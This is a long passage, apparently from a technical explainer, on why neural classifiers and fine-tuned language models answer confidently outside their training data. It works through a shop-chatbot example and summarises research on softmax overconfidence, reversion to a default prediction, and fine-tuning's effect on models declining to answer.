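The training data doesn't determine how far the change carries over to other questions. One fine-tuned assistant could stop saying "Sorry" to questions about delivery, returns and opening hours but still say it to anything else the shop hasn't covered, while another could stop saying it altogether. If both give identical replies to all 1,000 training questions, their losses are identical, so the loss doesn't favour the first. Which one the shop gets depends on the starting model and on how gradient descent happened to change its parameters.

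The same gap exists in the three-reply classifier. Its boundary between delivery and opening hours consists of the messages that score equally for both. When a training question falls on the wrong side of this boundary, or on the right side but too close, gradient descent moves the boundary. A boundary around all three kinds of question would separate them from questions about jobs, parking or the weather. Softmax over three replies can't represent that boundary, and even if it could, the loss would not determine where to draw it, because no training question lies outside it.

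Herta and Voigt (2019), in *Radial Prediction Layers*, illustrated this with points arranged in interlocking spirals. A network with a softmax layer learned to separate the spirals, then gave a high probability to one of them for a point far away from all the training data. Their alternative assigns each class a fixed position in the space of the network's outputs, and the class's probability depends on how far the output lands from it:

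probability of class j = exp(−β × distance to the position of class j)

The constant β sets how fast the probability falls with distance. With β at 2, an output 0.1 from the position for opening hours and about 2 from the other two gets probabilities of 0.82, 0.02 and 0.02. An output 1.5 away from all three gets 0.05 for each. Ordinary softmax probabilities always add up to 1, but these add up to only 0.15, which a developer can treat as a sign that the message belongs to none of the classes.

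The change barely affected accuracy on a standard set of handwritten digits (98.80 per cent, against 98.78 with softmax). When Herta and Voigt left some categories of photograph out of training, the network mostly gave low probabilities to pictures from those categories. But the radial layer measures distance after the network has processed the input. If the network places the hiring question right next to the questions about opening hours, the radial layer will produce as high a probability as softmax did.

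### The hiring question, word by word

A network will tend to do that when a new question shares a cue with a trained kind. In the simplest assistant, each word adds a number to each reply's score, so the cue is easy to find. Many customers ask "Is the shop open on Sunday?" or something close to it, and "is" and "shop" therefore come to count in favour of opening hours. These numbers are invented for illustration:

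| | Opening hours | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | −0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "is" | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| "the" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "shop" | 2.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| "hiring" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total score | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The exponentials of the total scores are 20.09, 1.65 and 1.22. They add up to 22.96, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities in the last row.

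"Hiring" is the only word that shows what the customer wants, and it contributes nothing. It never occurs in the training questions, so gradient descent never adjusted its numbers, which are still at their initial value of zero. The customer could leave the word out and get the same reply with the same probability. (With no familiar words at all, the starting scores alone would decide.)

The 0.87 is only the reply's share of the probability among the three replies on the list. A confidence cut-off would be a crude fix, because any cut-off high enough to reject the hiring question would also reject the genuine question about returns in the earlier example, which got only 0.69.

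The reply is also well written, which makes the error harder to notice. Somebody at the shop wrote it for a real question, so it is polite, accurate and in the shop's style. The customer who asked the mattress retailer's chatbot about deliveries in lockdown was in the same position. A question about delivery is similar to a request to check a postcode, and the training questions included nothing like the lockdown, which was what made this question different.

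### When the system can decline

Giving a model a way to decline does not solve the problem by itself. The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) originally had over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a phrase in the passage. Systems typically scored each position as a possible start or end of the answer and applied softmax across the positions, so they always selected some phrase. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to make SQuAD 2.0. Crowd workers wrote these to look like answerable ones.

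A strong system that had scored 86 per cent on the old version, measured by overlap with the right answer, scored 66 on the new one. About half of the new test questions were unanswerable, so a system that always answered could have scored only about 50. This system could decline, and its training had included unanswerable questions, so the fall reflects how hard it was to recognise them. Newer systems passed that score long ago, but the result shows that a system can be able to decline and still fail to recognise when it should.

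*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) separates them more clearly by comparing three systems on CLINC150, Larson and colleagues' dataset of 150 kinds of question. Two were classifiers trained on 15,000 in-scope questions and 250 out-of-scope ones, which had their own category. One classifier added up numbers for words and pairs of words, much like the shop's simplest assistant. The other was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a pretrained network from 2019. The third system, a small commercial language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, received no training examples, only the list of categories and the option of answering that none applied.

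| System | In-scope questions classified correctly (%) | Out-of-scope questions recognised (%) | "Out of scope" labels that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 90.7 | 36.4 | about 89 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.0 | 58.1 | about 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2 | 85.6 | about 84 |

The last column is calculated from the recall and F1 scores that Rodrigues and Vas report. RoBERTa had an output for declining and almost never used it wrongly, but it still assigned 419 of the 1,000 out-of-scope test questions to one of the 150 ordinary categories. 250 examples cover very little of what people might ask outside those categories. RoBERTa probably learned a boundary between the in-scope questions and things that resembled those 250 examples, which left many other out-of-scope questions on the in-scope side.

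Claude recognised far more of the out-of-scope questions, but it also wrongly labelled about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope questions as out of scope, against about ten for RoBERTa. This accounts for roughly half of Claude's deficit in in-scope accuracy. CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so Claude's training data may have included some of the test questions, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 27-point difference in recall.

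Rodrigues and Vas then removed the option to decline. They divided the 150 categories between two imaginary apps, 75 each, and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the first app only. It classified 96.8 per cent of the first app's test questions correctly. It was bound to get all of the second app's questions wrong, because it could output only the first app's labels. Claude, which received the relevant list of categories each time, scored 94.3 per cent on the first app and 93.9 per cent on the second.

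Narrow classifiers are still a good choice where almost every question is of a kind they were trained on. On a set of flight enquiries, RoBERTa scored 95.9 per cent and Claude 84.1. RoBERTa typically took 2.4 milliseconds per question, and Claude took about a second. Developers can also combine the two kinds of system, as *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* does. In that paper, fine-tuning a language model on examples whose options left out the right category raised out-of-scope recall from 40 to 70 per cent.

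### Language models that return to their training subject

If the shop fine-tunes a language model, the assistant writes its own replies, and the training data influences them in a different way. In *KnowSLM*, Harbola and Purwar (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 7,556 artificial dialogues about places to eat in Delhi. The number of parameters they trained was less than a thousandth of the model's total. When asked for recommendations, the model tended to name restaurants and cafés from the training data, sometimes at the expense of what the user had asked for. Harbola and Purwar observed this in the replies but didn't report a count. Their observation suggests that frequent names can displace better answers, but because the questions were still about food, it doesn't show how the model would answer questions about other subjects.

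Porwal, S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 1,260 questions and answers about Lamini, a software library. They found only weak evidence that the model inserted extra jargon from its training data. Its answers to test questions contained an average of 2.36 specialist terms, against 1.58 in the reference answers, but they were also nearly twice as long, at 86 words instead of 48. Per hundred words, the model used 2.7 specialist terms and the reference answers 3.3. On a smaller set of harder questions, the model used more, with 3.2 against 2.9. All the test questions were about Lamini, so the results don't show whether the model would use this jargon when answering questions on other subjects.

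Porwal and colleagues' tests of individual functions in the library are more informative. The model acceptably described 20 of the 23 functions with clear names, such as one for adding data or cancelling a job, but only 3 of the 16 with obscure names. The researchers then took nine functions that the model could name when given a description of a task, and asked it to pick each correct name from a list that included four similar made-up names. It succeeded once, which is slightly worse than guessing. The model appears to have worked out plausible answers from the words in the names and to have learned little about the functions themselves.

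One of the model's wrong answers resembles the shop's problem. Asked whether Lamini, which works mainly with text, could also process audio and video, the model wrote that it could, and praised the results. According to the reference answer, video would need other tools. Product documentation mostly describes what the product can do, so a confident "yes" is a natural continuation whether or not it is true. This example alone can't show that the training data caused the error.

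### Chat models that stop declining

Chat models have usually had some training in declining before anybody fine-tunes them for a task. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still decline after fine-tuning. They took two open chat models, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and checked that both declined appropriately when asked about things they didn't know about. They then fine-tuned the models on new facts. Two datasets contained invented facts, and the third came from news reports published after the models' training data ended. Afterwards they asked a separate set of questions that no model could be expected to answer, and people judged whether the replies acknowledged this.

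Their experiments used both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The table shows the percentage of replies that appropriately acknowledged a lack of knowledge.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3, full | Llama 3, LoRA | Qwen2.5, full | Qwen2.5, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
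| PISTOL (invented facts) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| TOFU (invented facts) | 0.0 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| News from 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 |

In one example, Shen and colleagues asked Llama 3 whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The original model wrote that it was not aware of any such announcement and asked for more context. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, which has nothing to do with the subject, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." After LoRA it named Ringo Starr. (The right answer was Pope Francis.)

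For each training question, Shen and colleagues made a copy about an invented subject. They then added a penalty to the loss if the model's output on the copy moved away from the original model's output. They wrote no new examples of declining. When Llama 3 learned the PISTOL facts by full fine-tuning, it acknowledged its ignorance 63.0 per cent of the time with this penalty, compared with zero without it. The penalty discouraged changes to the model's answers on neighbouring questions, which partly preserved its readiness to decline. Freezing most of the parameters, without the penalty, worked even better, at 80.6 per cent, so the amount of change to the model matters too. Combining the two methods raised the rate to 95.4 per cent.

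Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, found a similar loss after more ordinary question-answering training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different passages, then tested it on questions with false premises. The model became substantially less willing to admit ignorance. Further training on data that included examples of declining restored much of that willingness within 60 parameter updates. The researchers argue that fine-tuning had made the model worse at expressing what it did not know, but had left its internal recognition of such questions largely intact.

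The speed of the recovery fits that account, but some of it may be less selective than it looks. In the fuller results for this kind of retraining, the score for identifying questions with false premises rose from 56.5 to 68.6. But the model declined both answerable and unanswerable questions more often, and the gap between the two rates shrank slightly, from 23.3 to 20.9 percentage points. A model that declined every question would score 66.7 on a test with equal numbers of both kinds.

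Training by reward has a comparable effect when every training problem has a solution. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems and reported that the rate at which models declined to answer could fall by more than 80 per cent. After training, the chat version of Llama 3.1 declined at most 1 per cent of each of three sets of unanswerable questions.

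These experiments all used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is uncertain. They do show that further training can make a chat model less ready to decline, even when the training data contains nothing about declining.

### Whether this is overfitting

Suppose the shop collects 100,000 questions about delivery, returns and opening hours instead of 1,000. The accidental link between birthdays and returns disappears because it was noise, but the link between "Is the shop" and opening hours remains because it is signal that recurs in every new batch of such questions. The word "hiring" still never occurs. The assistant may now have the lowest error that any model could achieve on new questions from this source, but it will still give the opening hours to people who ask whether the shop is hiring.

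The usual remedies for overfitting do not help either. Stronger weight decay might halve all the numbers in the hiring calculation, which would reduce the probability of the opening hours from 0.87 to 0.65, but the reply would be the same. Early stopping depends on a validation set, which has the same gap as the training questions, so a language model's error on that set could keep falling while the model loses its readiness to decline.

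Strictly speaking, then, the hiring answer is not a case of overfitting. RoBERTa's results show the same distinction in real data. The network classified 96.0 per cent of new in-scope questions correctly, which it could not have done if it had mostly memorised quirks of its training questions, but it still missed two-fifths of the out-of-scope ones.

People say that such a model has "overfitted to its domain", meaning that training has made it good at a narrow range of questions and bad at everything else, and that it often treats other questions as part of that range. This common use of the word is understandable, but it can mislead a developer into thinking that more data of the same kind will fix the problem. If the shop collected 100,000 messages of whatever its customers wrote, some would be about jobs, and the assistant might improve. The improvement would come from the new kinds of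 question, and a few dozen of them could help more than another 99,000 about parcels.

A model can have both faults at once. The models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned reproduced the answers in their training data almost perfectly, and a shop that trains its assistant on the same 1,000 replies too many times could also damage its handling of ordinary questions. But the strict test hardly applies to isolated facts. Knowing one invented person's birthplace doesn't help a model work out another's, so it has no general pattern to miss while it memorises them.

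### What broad pretraining changes

Pretraining text includes "hiring" alongside words such as "vacancies", "staff" and "apply", so the word no longer contributes zero to a pretrained model's answer. The CLINC150 results suggest how much this helps. The pretrained model, RoBERTa, recognised 22 percentage points more of the out-of-scope questions than the word-based classifier, which learned from the same examples. Some of that gain may come from differences in the two models' design.

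RoBERTa still made errors even though its pretraining covered far more subjects than the 150 categories. Fine-tuning lowers the loss only when the network uses that knowledge to sort the training questions. If "shop" is enough to identify a question about opening hours, attending to the rest of the message does little to lower the loss. Claude avoided this problem because nobody had fine-tuned it on the 150 categories. It could compare the message with the whole list and conclude that nothing fitted.

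More of the same pretraining may not be enough to make a model decline reliably. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were no better at declining on average. Models that solved more maths problems also declined more appropriately when a problem lacked information, but on questions about events after the training data ended, more accurate models were worse at declining. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may have improved.

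Pretraining does not supply the shop's own facts either. A fine-tuned language model is likely to treat "Is the shop hiring?" as a question about jobs, so it will probably not reply with the opening hours. If fine-tuning has made it unlikely to decline, it may instead write that the shop is always looking for friendly people and that applicants should bring a CV to the counter. Because that answer is relevant, the customer has even less reason to suspect that it is made up.

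## What a neural network outputs far from its training data

The assistant sent the opening hours to a job seeker because "is" and "shop" were familiar cues. Other strange messages contain no familiar cue, or the same cue many times. Two results about such inputs seem to contradict each other. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network gives one answer almost total confidence far from its training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) finds that networks' predictions usually move towards one cautious, fixed prediction as inputs get stranger.

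The simplest assistant can do both. If a customer writes only "Vacancies?", a word that never occurs in the training questions, only the starting scores determine the output. In the earlier example these were 0.9 for delivery, 0.1 for returns and −0.3 for opening hours, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17. If the customer pastes "Is the shop hiring?" twice, every word counts twice, and the probability of opening hours rises from 0.87 to above 0.99, even though the second copy adds no information.

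### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. As long as the same ReLUs receive positive inputs, the whole network is therefore an affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. The number of ReLUs is finite, so the network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one affine function in each.

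Take a network with a single input x and two classes. Class B always scores 0, and class A scores

2 × max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 1)

The score for class A is 0 up to x = 0.5, then 2x − 1 up to x = 1, and x after that. It has no bends beyond x = 1, so it keeps growing as x increases. With the other class's score at 0, softmax gives class A a probability of 0.73 at x = 1, 0.993 at x = 5 and 0.99995 at x = 10. If all the training examples had x between 0 and 1, none of them supports the increase in confidence beyond x = 1.

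The theorem generalises this to any number of inputs. If no region has two classes with identical weights on the inputs, then for almost every input x, the probability of one class tends to 1 as x is multiplied by a growing number α. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly. The small network breaks the condition for inputs below 0.5, where both scores are always 0, so its confidence stays at 0.5 however far left the input moves. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine two classes having identical weights in a normally trained network, unless its output was constant.

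The proof has two steps. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot come back to it. As there are finitely many regions, the growing input must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, class k has the score α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ holds its weights and aₖ is its constant. Let m be the class with the largest vₖ · x. Then

probability of m = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(α(vₖ − vₘ) · x + aₖ − aₘ)]

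with the sum running over the other classes. Each (vₖ − vₘ) · x is negative, so every exponential shrinks to zero as α grows. The constants can delay this but not prevent it.

Temperature scaling does not prevent high confidence far from the training data either. Dividing the scores by 2 only moves the point where the small network reaches 0.99995 from x = 10 to x = 20. The result does depend on the type of unit, however. Hein and colleagues also analysed networks whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, all the bumps are close to zero, so all classes get nearly equal probabilities.

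The theorem has a gap for images, because pixel values have a maximum and can't be increased indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment in which they multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. Each of the four normally trained networks was still more than 95 per cent confident on at least 98.7 per cent of these images. In four other networks, whose training had also penalised confidence about noise, that share ranged from zero to 50.2 per cent. The problem can therefore occur with images that a camera could in principle produce, although nobody is likely to photograph anything like them.

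### The best prediction that ignores the input

Kang and colleagues' fixed prediction has an exact definition. Suppose a network had to give the same output f for every input. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the f with the lowest average loss L over the N training answers y₁ to y_N:

f* = arg min over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

With cross-entropy, the fixed set of probabilities with the lowest average loss matches the replies' frequencies in the training data. By the gradient rule given earlier, the average gradient for each score over the shop's 1,000 questions is the reply's probability minus its frequency. All the average gradients are therefore zero when the probabilities are 0.60 for delivery, 0.25 for returns and 0.15 for opening hours, which gives an average loss of 0.94. The average loss would be 1.10 if each reply had a probability of one third, and 1.85 if delivery had 0.98 and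 the others 0.01 each.

With squared error, the OCS is the average of the training answers. Some networks predict a number and a range of uncertainty around it, using a loss based on the bell curve. Their OCS is the average answer with a wide range, because the range has to cover all the training answers.

If the input contains nothing the shop's network can use, the network's output should therefore approach 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The simplest assistant's output for "Vacancies?" is already close to that. These probabilities are suitably cautious, but the program picks the largest one, and the job seeker receives an answer about delivery. The probabilities would give some warning to a developer who looked at them, but the job seeker sees only the reply.

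### How far networks drift towards it

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on inputs that differed from the training data. Some differences were artificial, such as blur or added noise. Others were natural, such as sketches of objects whose training images were photographs, or skin images from patients in another country. The losses used were cross-entropy, squared error on predicted rewards, and the bell-curve loss.

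To measure how much each test set differed from the training data, the researchers trained a small classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs. The OOD score is the average probability the classifier gave that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier can always tell them apart. As the OOD score rose, the distance between the networks' predictions and the OCS fell, and the trend was much the same for all three losses.

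A classifier becomes less confident when all its scores shrink towards zero. Shrinking alone would not explain why the networks with the bell-curve loss predicted a wider range of uncertainty on strange inputs, because that required one of their outputs to grow.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the OOD score has limits. A test set of only red cars from the training data would score high, even though the network would handle it well. The evidence from text is also thin. To strengthen the contrast in the Amazon dataset, they kept only the new reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident about examples they get wrong, so this choice probably exaggerates the drift.

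Networks also often drift only part of the way to the OCS. Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of ordinary networks on several kinds of image. The last column of the table shows the confidence a network would have if it fully reverted to the OCS.

| Training data | Own test images | Smoothed noise | Noise altered to raise confidence | Full reversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.00 | about 0.10 |
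| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Noise lowered the confidence of all three networks, as Kang and colleagues would expect. But the CIFAR-10 network was still 83 per cent confident about images of pure noise, when an even guess among its ten classes would give 10 per cent. Anyone using a drop in confidence to detect such images would miss many of them.

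### How the signal fades

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Kang and colleagues found that a trained network's matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, and that the training inputs lie mostly along them. For example, a layer might receive two numbers and output three times the first. A training input of (2, 0.2) produces 6. An input unlike the training data, such as (0.2, 2), is just as large but produces 0.6, because most of its size is in the second number, which the layer multiplies by zero.

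The signal loss compounds across layers. If each layer passes on only 40 per cent as much of its input as it would for familiar data, the signal after four layers is 2.6 per cent of its usual size. The layers also add constants, called biases, which do not depend on the input. When the signal has faded, the biases make up most of the output.

Kang and colleagues replaced the signal with zero near the end of the network to see what the biases produce by themselves. The output closely matched the OCS. In their measurements on digits and CIFAR-10, the signal also shrank in the later layers, and it shrank more as they rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. A larger network trained on ImageNet behaved the same way.

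Their mathematical analysis supports only part of this. It covers deep ReLU networks with two classes and idealised training, and shows that the signal can collapse unless it lies along a single narrow direction at each layer. If the network has only one bias, at the end, that bias depends on the training examples nearest to the boundary between the classes. It matches the OCS if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, but they may not. Real networks' biases do come close to the OCS, but this is an observation without a general proof.

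Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead the network, the signal grew instead of fading, and the predictions moved away from the OCS. The other exception was a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the OCS, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

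The speckled faces and the hiring question are both far from anything in the training data, but each contains a feature that the network has learned to use. The network reverts to the default only when an input lacks such features, and many questions that customers ask a shop have plenty of them.

### When the default is to decline

The OCS depends on the loss and the available outputs, so a developer can change it. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs 4 and declining earns 0. With ten equally common classes, always guessing the same one has an expected reward of

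0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5

The loss was squared error, so the OCS is the average reward of each action, which is −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for declining. A network that has reverted to the OCS therefore declines, because declining has the highest predicted reward.

For the shop, always sending the delivery reply would score 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1.0 on average, so the default would again be to decline. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 1, the same reply would score 0.2 and become the default. Declining is the better default when the penalty is above 1.5, or above 9 for a shop where nine questions in ten are about delivery.

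Just adding a fourth output called "decline" and training with cross-entropy would not have this effect. None of the 1,000 questions has that label, so its probability in the OCS is zero.

In tests on four image datasets, the reward-predicting networks declined more often as the images became stranger, and earned increasingly more than standard classifiers, which never declined. On ordinary images the two did about equally well. The comparison flatters reward prediction, because the classifiers had no way to decline. With these rewards it pays to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds 80 per cent, and a developer could apply that cut-off to an ordinary classifier. Kang and colleagues did include a classifier with such a cut-off, but they calibrated it on the strange images themselves and used it as an upper limit. They wanted to show that the default matters and did not claim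 to have the best method. (Detectors and extra output classes are among the alternatives.)

A good default would help with "Vacancies?" but probably not with "Is the shop hiring?", because the familiar words would still lead the network to predict a high reward for sending the opening hours. The results on CLINC150 are consistent with this. The out-of-scope label had more training examples than any other, so it is the most probable label in the OCS, at 1.6 per cent compared with 0.7 per cent for each of the others. Yet the fine-tuned RoBERTa network missed about two-fifths of the out-of-scope test questions. If its default was anywhere near the OCS, something in those questions must have outweighed it.

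### How both results can hold

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that a network's output grows without limit when the output can be any number, the input has few dimensions and no layer normalises the signal. They attribute reversion to outputs with a limited range, normalisation, and inputs with so many dimensions that, when one is unfamiliar, the network's biases mostly determine the output.

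Softmax keeps every probability between 0 and 1, which is consistent with Hein and colleagues' prediction that one probability will be close to 1 far from the training data. Their theorem depends on whether the scores before softmax can grow, and in a ReLU network they can.

Dimension matters because two random directions are usually close to perpendicular when there are many dimensions. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Its typical size is about 0.7 in two dimensions, but only about 0.02 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Real images are not random, so this only roughly explains why strange inputs so often align poorly with the few directions that the weights respond to.

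The output also depends on how the input differs from the training data. Hein and colleagues keep the input's direction and increase its size without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly change its content and leave its size roughly alone. One network can therefore show both results. Suppose it has two classes with frequencies 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a default gap of 0.405 between the scores, and a strange input adds only 0.02 to that gap. Multiplying the input by α makes the gap 0.405 + 0.02α.

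| Size of the strange input (α) | Gap between the scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.41 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 10.41 | 0.99997 |

At ordinary size the network has practically reverted to its default. At 500 times that size it is certain, for no better reason.

Layer normalisation prevents the behaviour shown in the last rows of this table. It subtracts the average from a layer's values and divides the results by the values' standard deviation, so 1, 2 and 3 and 100, 200 and 300 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses idealised networks of infinite width, trained until they fit their data. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. With one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the average output over random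 starting weights stays within a fixed bound for every input.

The bound depends on training as well as design. Ziomek and colleagues also proved that a normalised network can fit the same data with other parameter settings that leave its outputs unbounded, so their guarantee relies on gradient descent not reaching those settings. Bounded scores can still produce high confidence, since a gap of 8 between two scores gives the higher one a probability of 0.9997.

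Normalisation can stop the scores from growing, but networks drift towards the default even without it. Kang and colleagues trained networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, and the signal faded in all of them. Rocha and colleagues treat normalisation in general as a cause of reversion, which is too broad. Batch normalisation, common in image networks, uses stored averages after training, so it is just another affine step and Hein and colleagues' theorem still applies.

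Neither behaviour makes the answer correct. Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a small surface area, then tested the networks on proteins with a larger one. They scored the predictions by the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect and always predicting the average scores 0. Layer normalisation raised the score on the larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50, which still left half the variation unexplained. On proteins like those in training, the scores were 0.58 and 0.60, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between the two designs. Rocha and colleagues consider reversion the more dangerous behaviour in some respects, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurdly large one.

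### The claim that only exact representations extrapolate

Rocha and colleagues draw the much wider conclusion that a system can generalise to an input outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. They call this exactness at inference. In their view, a close approximation is not enough, because its accuracy comes from fitting data within the training region.

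A simple example is a ReLU network trained on y = x² between −3 and 3. The curve's slope at x = 3 is about 6, and the network continues from there in a straight line, roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 it predicts 27 where the true value is 36, and at x = 60 it would predict 351 instead of 3,600. A ReLU network trained on the absolute value of x extrapolates almost perfectly, because that function consists of two straight pieces, which a ReLU network can represent exactly.

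Replacing the ReLU with a smoother unit changed the network's outputs far from the training data, but they were still wrong. With GELU, a unit common in language models, the output for x = 200 was about 1,100, while the right answer was 40,000. With sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper limit, the curve flattened out at around 20 on both sides.

Rocha and colleagues extend the argument to when a model should decline to answer. In one experiment the true rule was sin(x² + y²), which repeats as the distance from the centre grows. A program that searched through formulas recovered the rule from nearby points, and could then identify that the data already determined the values at 56.3 per cent of the distant test points. A group of neural networks failed on those points, with an error above 4 even though the true values stay between −1 and 1. A detector based on distance from the training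 data would have needlessly declined to answer them. They conclude that a system can reliably determine when to decline only if it has committed to an exact hypothesis.

The examples are sound, but the general claim is contested, and its proponents acknowledge that it is not a theorem. The difficulty lies partly in what they would accept as a counterexample. The network would have to match exactly a rule it cannot represent, with no decline in accuracy, on test inputs chosen to make it fail. Few useful systems meet that standard. A network that explains half the variation in unfamiliar proteins has generalised to some extent, and the criterion does little to explain why one approximation generalises better than another.

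The conclusion about declining is even weaker in a case like the shop's, because no formula connects delivery times with job vacancies and so there is nothing exact to recover. The assistant only has to recognise that it lacks the information. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised most of the out-of-scope questions in CLINC150, and Kang and colleagues' reward-predicting networks declined more often on images that differed more from their training data. Rocha and colleagues are right that such systems offer no guarantee, but developers can still use them to reduce invented answers.

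### From classifiers to language models

Hein and colleagues' theorem does not transfer directly to language models, so it does not explain why they can be confident and wrong. Language models contain steps that are not piecewise affine, including layer normalisation and attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Their inputs also come from a fixed list of tokens, so a user can repeat a token but cannot make it 500 times larger.

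The OCS has a counterpart in language models. A model that ignored the preceding text would minimise its cross-entropy by giving each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the distribution that models default to when they are very uncertain. In Pythia 410M, a small open model, less certain predictions were closer to the token frequencies. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, since any two spread-out distributions tend to be fairly similar. The paper's stronger evidence is that individual units raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. If the scores equalled those logarithms, softmax would return exactly the token frequencies, so these units move the model's output towards or away from the default.

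Stolfo and colleagues also studied units that lower confidence in another way. Just before softmax, the model multiplies its internal activity by a matrix to get a score for each token. A few directions in that activity have almost no direct effect on the scores. Some units add activity in those directions, which increases the total size that the final layer normalisation divides by. If the useful activity has size 3 and such a unit adds 4 at right angles to it, the total grows from 3 to 5 and every score shrinks to 60 per cent of its original value. Scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become 0.60, 1.32 and 0.18, and the top probability falls from 0.69 to 0.55 while the order stays the same. They found these units in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

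In Kang and colleagues' classifiers, confidence falls because the signal fades, whereas the model in Stolfo and colleagues' study adds activity that dilutes the signal. It seems to have learned to do this because training heavily penalizes overconfident mistakes. But the study used mostly ordinary text, where a prediction can be uncertain even when the input is not unusual. Its results do not show that an unfamiliar question triggers either mechanism.

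A model that defaulted to token frequencies at every step would write strings of common words like "the" and "of" rather than an answer. To write a fluent but irrelevant answer, a model must be strongly influenced by the text so far. Once the shop's assistant has written "We are open from", a time of day is by far the most likely continuation, whatever the customer asked. Any fallback would have to show in the content, such as which hour or name the model supplies. Only tests on whole answers can show whether fine-tuned language models have a typical answer for questions they know nothing about.

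## What a fine-tuned language model says when it does not know

An image classifier tends to fall back on one cautious prediction when an input contains nothing it can use. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that fine-tuned language models have a similar default, which comes only from the fine-tuning examples that needed facts the model did not have. If the replies in those examples were definite answers, the model will later give the same kind of answer to any unfamiliar question, and if they were "I don't know", it will decline.

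### New facts and new kinds of question

Kang and colleagues distinguish between questions outside a model's pretraining and questions outside its fine-tuning. In their account, a model that lacks the facts gives a plausible but false answer, while a question unlike any in the fine-tuning data tends to produce nonsense. They studied only the first kind, and their test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions, so the form was always familiar.

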